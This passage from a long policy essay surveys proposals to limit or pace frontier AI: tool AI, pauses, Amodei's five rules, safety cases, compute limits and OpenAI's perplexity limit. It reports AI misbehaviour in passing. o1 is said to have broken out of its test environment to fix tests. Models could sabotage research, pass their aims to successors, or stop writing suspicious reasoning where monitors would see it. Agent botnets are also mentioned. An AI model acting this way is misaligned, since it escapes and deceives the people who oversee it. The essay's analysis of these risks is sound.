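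| A coding agent left to run for days | Strong | Strong | Strong | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

The chatbot is the hardest to place. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform complex, multi-step tasks without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. So a model that can run for days once a developer connects it to tools belongs in the bottom row, even when a customer only chats with it.

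Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tools, but by a narrow system he means one with a fixed, limited set of tasks that developers specifically designed and trained it for. Today's coding agents don't fit that description, even if they are used only to write software. They run on general models, and an agent that can write and run any program can do most of what a person can do with a computer.

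Aguirre would keep the "gates" closed to full AGI, which he defines as a system that performs roughly all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without help. A system can be strong in all three properties and still fall far short of that, so the bottom row is not a ban.

The properties are also hard to keep apart, as a piece of Aguirre's arithmetic helps to show. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that it can't correct its mistakes. Its chance of completing the task is

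P(success) = *p*^*n*

To complete a 20-step task half the time, a model needs to be about 97% reliable at each step. At 99.9%, it can complete a task of nearly 700 steps equally often. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but a developer who only wants a more accurate model still gets one that can work alone for longer. Aguirre says that early general models stayed tool-like largely because they weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions.

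### What a tool may do

Tool AI is AI that stays a controllable instrument because it doesn't combine high levels of all three properties. A tool could be superhuman at one kind of task, or a clever general system that answers questions but takes no action. Aguirre also suggests using half of a fixed computing budget for general training and half for making the model excellent at a narrower range of work.

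Developers could also combine several limited components, none of them close to AGI, into one powerful system. Ordinary software would connect the components, and people could follow what passes between them. This takes more engineering than training one enormous model, but Aguirre hopes the limits on computation he also proposes would make the extra work worthwhile.

He sets two conditions for control. People must remain central to what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Makers of other dangerous products already publish figures such as the average time between failures. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Researchers can currently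 prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, so they are far from proving them for a frontier model. A developer could still offer statistical evidence, but that is weaker when a model behaves differently under test.

To keep tools from leading to what he wants to prevent, he would forbid systems that replicate and evolve, that improve themselves without human direction, or that developers design to deceive people or escape confinement. He would also restrict the release of powerful open-weight models.

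Liability would push companies towards tools before regulators were ready. The opponents of restraint in Section 2 favour liability instead of rules about what companies may build, but Aguirre uses it to influence what they build. A developer of a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by proving that it was safe. Judges could also order companies to stop dangerous work, which partly answers the objection that compensation comes too late.

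Aguirre acknowledges that tools could help people make weapons, impersonate others or manipulate users, and that they would still displace many workers. His answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear...maybe". He is more hopeful about systems that stay comparable to the best of early 2025, which were far less capable than those of December 2026.

### How the idea developed

The idea dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like a map application, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

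Critics doubted that advice is always harmless. The LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* includes the example of a system that has to get rid of a disease. It predicts that a terrifying report would drive the patient to suicide, which would also end the disease, so it issues the report. A commenter replied that this system is an agent, because it chooses its words for their effect. In a tool, the search for the right answer is separate from the choice of how to present it. Modern chatbots don't clearly pass that test, because human raters score many of their answers during post-training, so developers reward the chatbots partly for their effect on readers.

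The claim that existing models are enough appeared early in the current AI boom. The LessWrong post *Current AI models seem sufficient for low risk beneficial AI* probably dates from the winter of 2022–23, since it mentions ChatGPT but not GPT-4. It says companies could turn the models of the time into useful tutors, search tools and creative software without much more scaling. Those models mostly did what people told them, and even researchers who expected powerful AI soon didn't think the models could take over the world. The post expresses some concern about misinformation, help for criminals and models that improve themselves, but judges the benefits larger.

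The post argued for using existing models carefully but did not call for a ban on stronger ones. Its author hoped that success with small models would draw companies away from large ones, but admitted it might instead attract investment into larger, riskier models. Investors have since put enormous sums into larger models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used by AI developers.

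Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for tools as a national strategy. His essay *The Hopium Wars*, published by October 2024, attacks the plan for democracies to race ahead of China to AGI. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks both sides would lose if either built AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it.

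Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This makes tools controllable by definition, so the difficulty is deciding which systems are tools. Aguirre's three properties are useful because they help decide this without first settling whether control has succeeded. Tegmark relies on measured evidence instead. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in any given hour, and he wants similar figures for AGI. Until a company can supply them, AGI would be treated like a drug that regulators haven't approved. He would restrict its development as well as its sale, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic. Companies would then have a strong reason to work on control, because solving it would open a very profitable market.

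Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, would remove almost all autonomy from AI systems. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them. It could speed up research. It could also make other AI systems safer by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that the action could be blocked if the chance was too high.

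This design comes closest to the separation the LessWrong commenter wanted. A person could still turn this purely predictive system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He mentions training oracles to avoid questions about what to do, though this would also make them less useful.

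The latest proposal is blunter. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold and voice models, and that companies could still sell inference. They would spend the pause making models more reliable and secure, closing the loopholes that let users bypass safeguards, and helping to repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. He had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before he spoke.

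His pause sorts training runs mainly by size, so it doesn't require a theory of what a tool is, but it could miss a dangerous system that a developer trains in a small run. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink on the same panel, said that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

### A line that keeps moving

The best-known attempt to stop at a particular model is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Aguirre and Tegmark belong. It called on every lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories soon after publication, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The letter said that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had while developers made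 them safer and more accurate.

The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by more than 134,000 people, asks for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. It doesn't name a model as the limit, and *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't set a limit either.

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra became a candidate for the point at which scaling should stop, although the clearest proposal came from an opinion column rather than a formal campaign. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* asked whether people should decline a model they may never fully understand. The columnist complained that new models every quarter leave no time to take stock.

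| When | Who | Where the line falls | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | GPT-4 | Training anything more powerful, for at least six months |
| By October 2024 | Max Tegmark | AGI | Development and sale, until companies can give quantitative safety guarantees |
| March 2025 | Anthony Aguirre | Full AGI and superintelligence, with a limit on computation | Development, until people can show it is safe and choose it together |
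| Autumn 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Development, until there is scientific agreement and public support |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Nothing yet |
| Autumn 2026 | TechRadar columnist | GPT-6 Astra | Acceptance of the model |
| November 2026 | Dan Hendrycks | The largest training runs | Those runs, indefinitely |

Proposed limits defined by an ability have moved less than this list suggests. Tegmark's objection to uncontrolled AGI applies as well in December 2026 as it did in 2024. The limit "no further than the present models" has moved because the present models keep changing.

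Critics can reasonably object that developers passed GPT-4 long ago and the catastrophe that many people feared hasn't happened. GPT-4 is strong in only one of Aguirre's three properties, so a lasting stop there would have come well before the point he considers dangerous. People would have gone without everything useful that stronger models have done since. Anyone who now proposes to stop at Astra has to explain why it is a better place to stop than GPT-4 was in 2023.

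However, the letter's signatories claimed only that nobody could reliably control such systems. They wanted time for labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols that independent auditors would oversee. They didn't predict that the next model would be a disaster, so a few years without catastrophe can't refute their claim. Evidence that the protocols now exist would be more relevant, but according to Rodriguez, each company still sets its own limits, grades its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

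CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". By December, the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. A conditional stop should end once the faults are fixed, and OpenAI may well have fixed them, but the company had set the bar itself.

Supporters also have a practical reason to move the line with each release. Aguirre points out that people can hardly withdraw a system once it has spread. A campaigner who demanded a return to GPT-4 in 2026 would fail, so the realistic demand is to stop at whatever exists. When the line moves for this reason, it is mainly because nobody heeded earlier lines, and its location is no evidence of safety. Supporters therefore have to show with every release that people can control the newest models. If they only assume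 it, the line could move to include systems that people cannot control, without anyone having chosen that.

### Why tools turn into agents

Even a well-chosen stopping point would face commercial pressure. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems confined to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. A programming tool that suggests a fix has to wait for a person to try it, while an agent can run the tests itself, see what failed and try again at once. The agent can also learn from the results of its own actions, and learn how to learn better, whereas the tool depends on what people choose to show it.

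The companies' behaviour since then fits this argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, observes that companies deliberately build agents because customers want them. It adds that developers can't simply choose a docile tool, because training a model to solve hard problems tends to make it more persistent. During one test, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its environment to repair faulty tests.

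A LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by logic alone. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. So the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent and let it do the work.

One reply is that agents don't have to replace tools everywhere. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting fixed data, without acting in the world, so the part that does most of the thinking could still be a tool. But if making that model an agent takes only a thin extra layer, the layer is easy to add. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that better planning tools would make later agents more dangerous, because the agents could use the tools from the start. The post also considers the opposite of Aguirre's policy, speeding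 up agents and holding back tools, so that agents arrive when there is less for them to exploit.

These arguments greatly weaken the hope that companies will stop at tools voluntarily. They weaken the case for a rule less, since Aguirre wants strict liability precisely because the market rewards the dangerous combination, and pressure to build something isn't evidence that building it is wise.

The premise about benefits is harder to defend, because if customers value agents so highly, giving them up can't be a trivial loss. Aguirre can answer that much of the demand comes from competition. Programmers and artists already feel forced to use AI because others will undercut them if they don't, and a firm may adopt agents for the same reason even if it would prefer that nobody had them. That is plausible for some uses of agents, but less so where an agent does something people want for its own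 sake, such as running a long series of experiments on a neglected disease, and a tool would need far more human labour to do the same.

### Whether today's agents are still tools

A more immediate difficulty is that the companies may already have passed the line. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Latent Space's writers, who had early access, say that Astra directs other agents and stays coherent over billions of tokens (fragments of text) in a single task. They are enthusiasts, so their account should be discounted somewhat, but Anthropic's eight-day experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests something similar.

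By Aguirre's criteria, such agents are strong in all three properties. They direct their own searches for security flaws, and the models behind them also write essays and do mathematics. These agents belong in the bottom row of his table of tiers, where a developer would have needed government approval before training.

Some people go further and say that AGI has arrived. Axios reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI ended Astra's press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Constantin notes that Hodak also counts today's models as AGI. Aguirre's definition of full AGI is much more demanding, and the models' weak results in Epoch AI's office trial and on METR's judgment tasks suggest that they don't meet it. By his definition, today's agents are in the danger zone but short of the full AGI he most wants to prevent.

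Supporters of a stop could allow everything short of full AGI, which would keep current agents on the market. But they would then need evidence that operators can correct and stop those agents and can tell whether they are obeying, because calling them "tools" is no longer evidence of this. Research agents matter most because their work could start the runaway that Aguirre fears. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

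Alternatively, companies could keep the models and reduce their autonomy by shortening unattended runs, limiting access to tools and requiring a person to approve important decisions. This would need no new training, and a company could do it for any model that runs only on its own servers, but not for open-weight models.

Under the pause Hendrycks described, companies would train nothing larger but could keep selling inference, including the inference that agents run on. Aguirre's criteria, by contrast, would put today's most autonomous products under much tighter control, so following them would mean stepping back from the present frontier as well as stopping there.

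## The case for continuing more slowly, on conditions

Some people who share Aguirre's fear of runaway self-improvement would still let developers build models stronger than today's, but more slowly and only under certain conditions. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now take this position, and on 30 November 2026 they published separate proposals within hours of each other.

*Pacing the Frontier* said in July that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Its signatories didn't all agree on what should come next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if countries did it together, and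 that a bad version could make matters worse.

### Why neither a race nor a stop

Dario Amodei makes the fullest case for this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

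Amodei believes people can build AI safely because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed in advance. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether operators lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. A stop would then sacrifice a great deal to avoid a danger that careful work could mostly remove, and it would leave the world without well-built AI to defend against AI built carelessly or maliciously.

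The same view counts against racing, because careful work takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that he became convinced developers were going too fast because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

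Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a lot about building AI well and about how it goes wrong. He believes that using an extra year or two to improve alignment, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also spend the time on testing, on running systems more reliably and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

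This is a better answer to "what would you do with the time?" than advocates of the 2023 pause could give. Amodei's reasons against a full stop are less complete. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason against a pause by America alone, but not against one that every relevant country joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause, and finds no explanation of why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Without that explanation, the promise to stop means little, because Anthropic would have to notice the problem first.

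Amodei defends running an AI company despite having these worries with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

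### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, which gives some independent support to Amodei's first reason. The estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

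Much of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when METR reported. These models make it much harder to argue that the change was a single jump when Mythos appeared. Someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models also mean that a law that applied only when a company released a model would miss much of what worries Amodei.

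The estimate has weaknesses. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

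METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them partly on safety grounds, because explaining what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He acknowledges that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Anyone who wants to control the pace of AI development faces this conflict, because publishing the best evidence for slowing down may also show companies how to speed up.

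### Amodei's five rules

In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry coordinate the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. His November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five of its principles.

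Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would also have to publicly report serious incidents. Mowshowitz supports this but thinks a company could easily satisfy the rules with an uninformative report. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside the policy it treats as its real one. Independent checks can show where a company's own report falls short. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

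A government agency or government-licensed outside testers would then have to examine the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists the main subjects as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the authorities could block the model's release, its training or its use inside the company.

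This is the power that Sacks fears. Amodei would limit it with a well-defined administrative process, so that officials couldn't make secret or arbitrary decisions. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and designs policies for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. But he would still rather the government made those judgments than the companies, which have a stake in the answer.

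The other rules depend heavily on embedded evaluators, independent people with roughly the same access as employees. They could check whether a company was doing what it claimed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators in September, and OpenAI followed.

Outside reviewers had less freedom under earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. They expect different terms in future. McCandlish says that METR's work on the speed-up was also separate from the new programme, so the heavy redactions in that work don't show that Anthropic has broken its promise. Mowshowitz thinks the promise is already weakening,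 because companies have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

Amodei's most original rule is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use models for routine work such as writing code that filters data. Amodei worries about "full" recursive self-improvement, without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. To keep companies from reaching that point, the rule would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait. Research could continue with older models while people studied the new one.

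The rule would affect fast progress most. If AI research takes years to automate, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a company loses little when its newest assistant arrives two months late. If each model can quickly build a better one, the wait delays every step. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point in *How to pace the US frontier*, and suggests that people who doubt that AI progress will run away could therefore accept the rule. It also notes that a wait would delay when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

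Finally, Amodei would tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would need safety and security to match, and the authorities could block its training or use until it had them. But developers and outsiders can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a company alone decides when its models have crossed a threshold, its safeguards might therefore take effect late, even if it acts in good faith.

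Amodei wants this law to be a minimum, so states could go further in most areas. He would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that had followed every rule would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. He thinks neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

| Amodei's proposed rule | Anthropic's own practice in December 2026 |
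|---|---|
| Risk assessments for training, internal use and release | It publishes risk reports |
| Outside testing, with power to block | Outsiders test its models, but the company decides what to do |
| Embedded evaluators | It has begun working with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Safeguards that match capability | It has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve them |

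The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

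Anthropic is also using the delay to move staff to safety work. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable or run them, now work on safety and related problems, and the company is transferring more than 100 others. It trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can access.

Outsiders can't easily check the size of the sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic supplied both the original November date and the new January one. The post also claims that the company had told investors in October, before its stock-market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is similarly hard to check, because Anthropic can use a new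 model for safety and security research during the wait and decides for itself which research counts. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if they had enough access.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the steps Amodei proposes are absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He once thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85, and he wants the car to stop. He also objects that Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone. He argues that if a company believes its work could destroy the world, it should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do.

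Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that slowed down a lot on its own would soon have no leading models to study and much less influence on other companies. That helps explain why Amodei wants a law. It doesn't explain why Anthropic can't slow down by more than 14 days, which Amodei describes only as a first step that the company may extend.

### How much time the waits would buy

Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He calls the six-generation assumption optimistic because fewer may remain. He also assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait.

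Dropping that last assumption makes the delay shorter, because researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose that there are *n* generations, that each wait lasts *W* days, and that work with the older model goes at a fraction *f* of the speed it would have had with the new one. The total delay is then

delay = *n* × *W* × (1 − *f*)

If the older model allows two-thirds of the speed, Häggström's 84 days shrink to 28.

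The AI Futures Project uses a much more detailed model of how AI might automate AI research. Lifland gives the model's results for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |
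| A wait of 14 days | It continues throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks to automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| Six weeks' delay to pretraining | Other research and development continue | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also calls the assumptions behind the top row generous. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its model in many small steps might avoid some of it. The group's forecasters also disagree about the starting point. In August, their median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030.

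The estimate for pretraining is surprisingly small, probably because a company can keep improving its methods during the delay and use them in the postponed run. Lifland thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. Amodei also expects small-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. Even if the true figure were several times larger, the six weeks would matter more for the security work Anthropic does during them than for how much they delay dangerous models.

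A longer wait would help more. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each new model before AI researchers did, which would give people time to react.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on Lifland's figures the wait Amodei recommends would bring at most five months. The government could extend it, and Amodei's other rules might add further delay. Lifland also objects that making the risk *very small* would take many years of slower progress. He doesn't expect researchers to learn to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research now while governments negotiate.

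Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so neither number is reliable. But to make his case, Amodei needs a reason to think that a year or two would be enough, not just that extra months would help. The only one he offers is the promise of what researchers are learning from today's models.

### Whether safety cases can hold the line

Time matters less if developers can't pass a threshold until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. A company would make a safety case, and an independent reviewer would judge it. In August, the AI Futures Project thought that such a system, if well run, would be the best way to pace AI. For example, if a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims, a general slowdown would be a clumsy response. The company should withdraw that model, and a system that measured risk directly would reward it for doing so.

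The group's own example shows how permissive such a system could be. It imagines a limit of roughly 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The group chose the limit to fit a scenario in which unrestrained development carried a 75% risk and American regulation could reduce it to about 40% without the United States losing its lead to China. It pointed out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can therefore accept a safety case that doesn't make people safe in the ordinary sense.

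Assessors would also have to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, under pressure from companies that want approval. A government could use those judgments to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland had concluded that safety cases were the wrong way to control the pace of AI development for now, and preferred a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

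In one version from August, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that secretly used the safety share of its computing power to improve its models would then help its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide exactly what counts as safety research.

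Such a limit is easier to check than a safety case and treats companies alike, but it is cruder. The group expected it to provide most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak, although extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models are better at helping with safety research. Amodei's thresholds are meant to take effect at that later stage. The two methods could be combined by limiting computing power until assessors knew enough to judge safety cases well.

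### OpenAI's limit on how far AI exceeds people

In their statement for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore propose a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Aguirre also doubts that people could direct an AI so much smarter than they are, but he wouldn't let developers build superintelligence at all without strong proof of safety.

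Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The same standards would apply to all companies, so that careful ones didn't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards.

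To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity alongside other evaluations, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

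perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model scores 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

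The measure is attractive because it changes gradually as models improve, and because testers can calculate it on fresh text instead of writing a new exam each time models master the old one. But scores would be comparable only if companies used the same unseen text and allowed for the different ways their models divide it into tokens.

A more basic problem is that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing time during use. These can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. Perplexity also can't be converted into a distance from human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. The limit would therefore have to depend heavily on the "other evaluations."

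At the first threshold, they would concentrate on monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a model's outputs and written reasoning what it is doing and why. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Putting monitorability first makes sense, because other evidence of safety is worth less if people can't tell what a model is doing. But a developer could make a model look easier to monitor by penalising suspicious reasoning until the model stopped writing it down. The AI Futures Project counts not penalising that reasoning among the safer but more expensive choices that good rules would reward.

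Altman and Brockman don't name a perplexity score at which developers must stop, a minimum level of monitorability, or anyone to enforce either. They concede that applying the standards will take some judgment. As a first step, OpenAI has published its own perplexity over time. Other companies can compare themselves with it, but it doesn't yet restrain anyone.

### Preparing to slow down later

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would prepare for pacing but not start it yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that companies are moving quickly towards automated AI research. They are less sure how much it will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They also fear that a public backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

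If pacing became necessary, the government would set thresholds for when automated research was likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Unlike a general slowdown, this might bring useful AI to hospitals and businesses sooner while the frontier moved more slowly. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly should find that appealing.

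The institute's recommendations also have to be worth adopting even if the danger never appears, so most of them are modest. It wants governments to learn more about what happens inside AI companies, hire people who understand it, strengthen society's defences, and pay for technology that lets rivals check each other's promises. Fist, Khan and colleagues would require companies to report how they manage the risks of automated research, but would let them decide whether to publish most technical details of their progress. The FRONTIER Act, a bill they discuss, would require companies to report confidentially on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, and to give notice of critical incidents within 72 hours.

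Moving effort away from "the most risky research" would be hard. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and companies know far more than regulators about which is which. Fist, Khan and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, especially if the government does it badly. They want to prepare now because they think their preferred version will otherwise be impossible to carry out when it is needed.

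## The precautionary case, and how delay is weighed against risk

Fist, Khan and colleagues would prepare now and slow AI development only if the danger became clearer. Supporters of precaution would stop before then. They argue that when a mistake could be irreversible, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build something, and that the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety.

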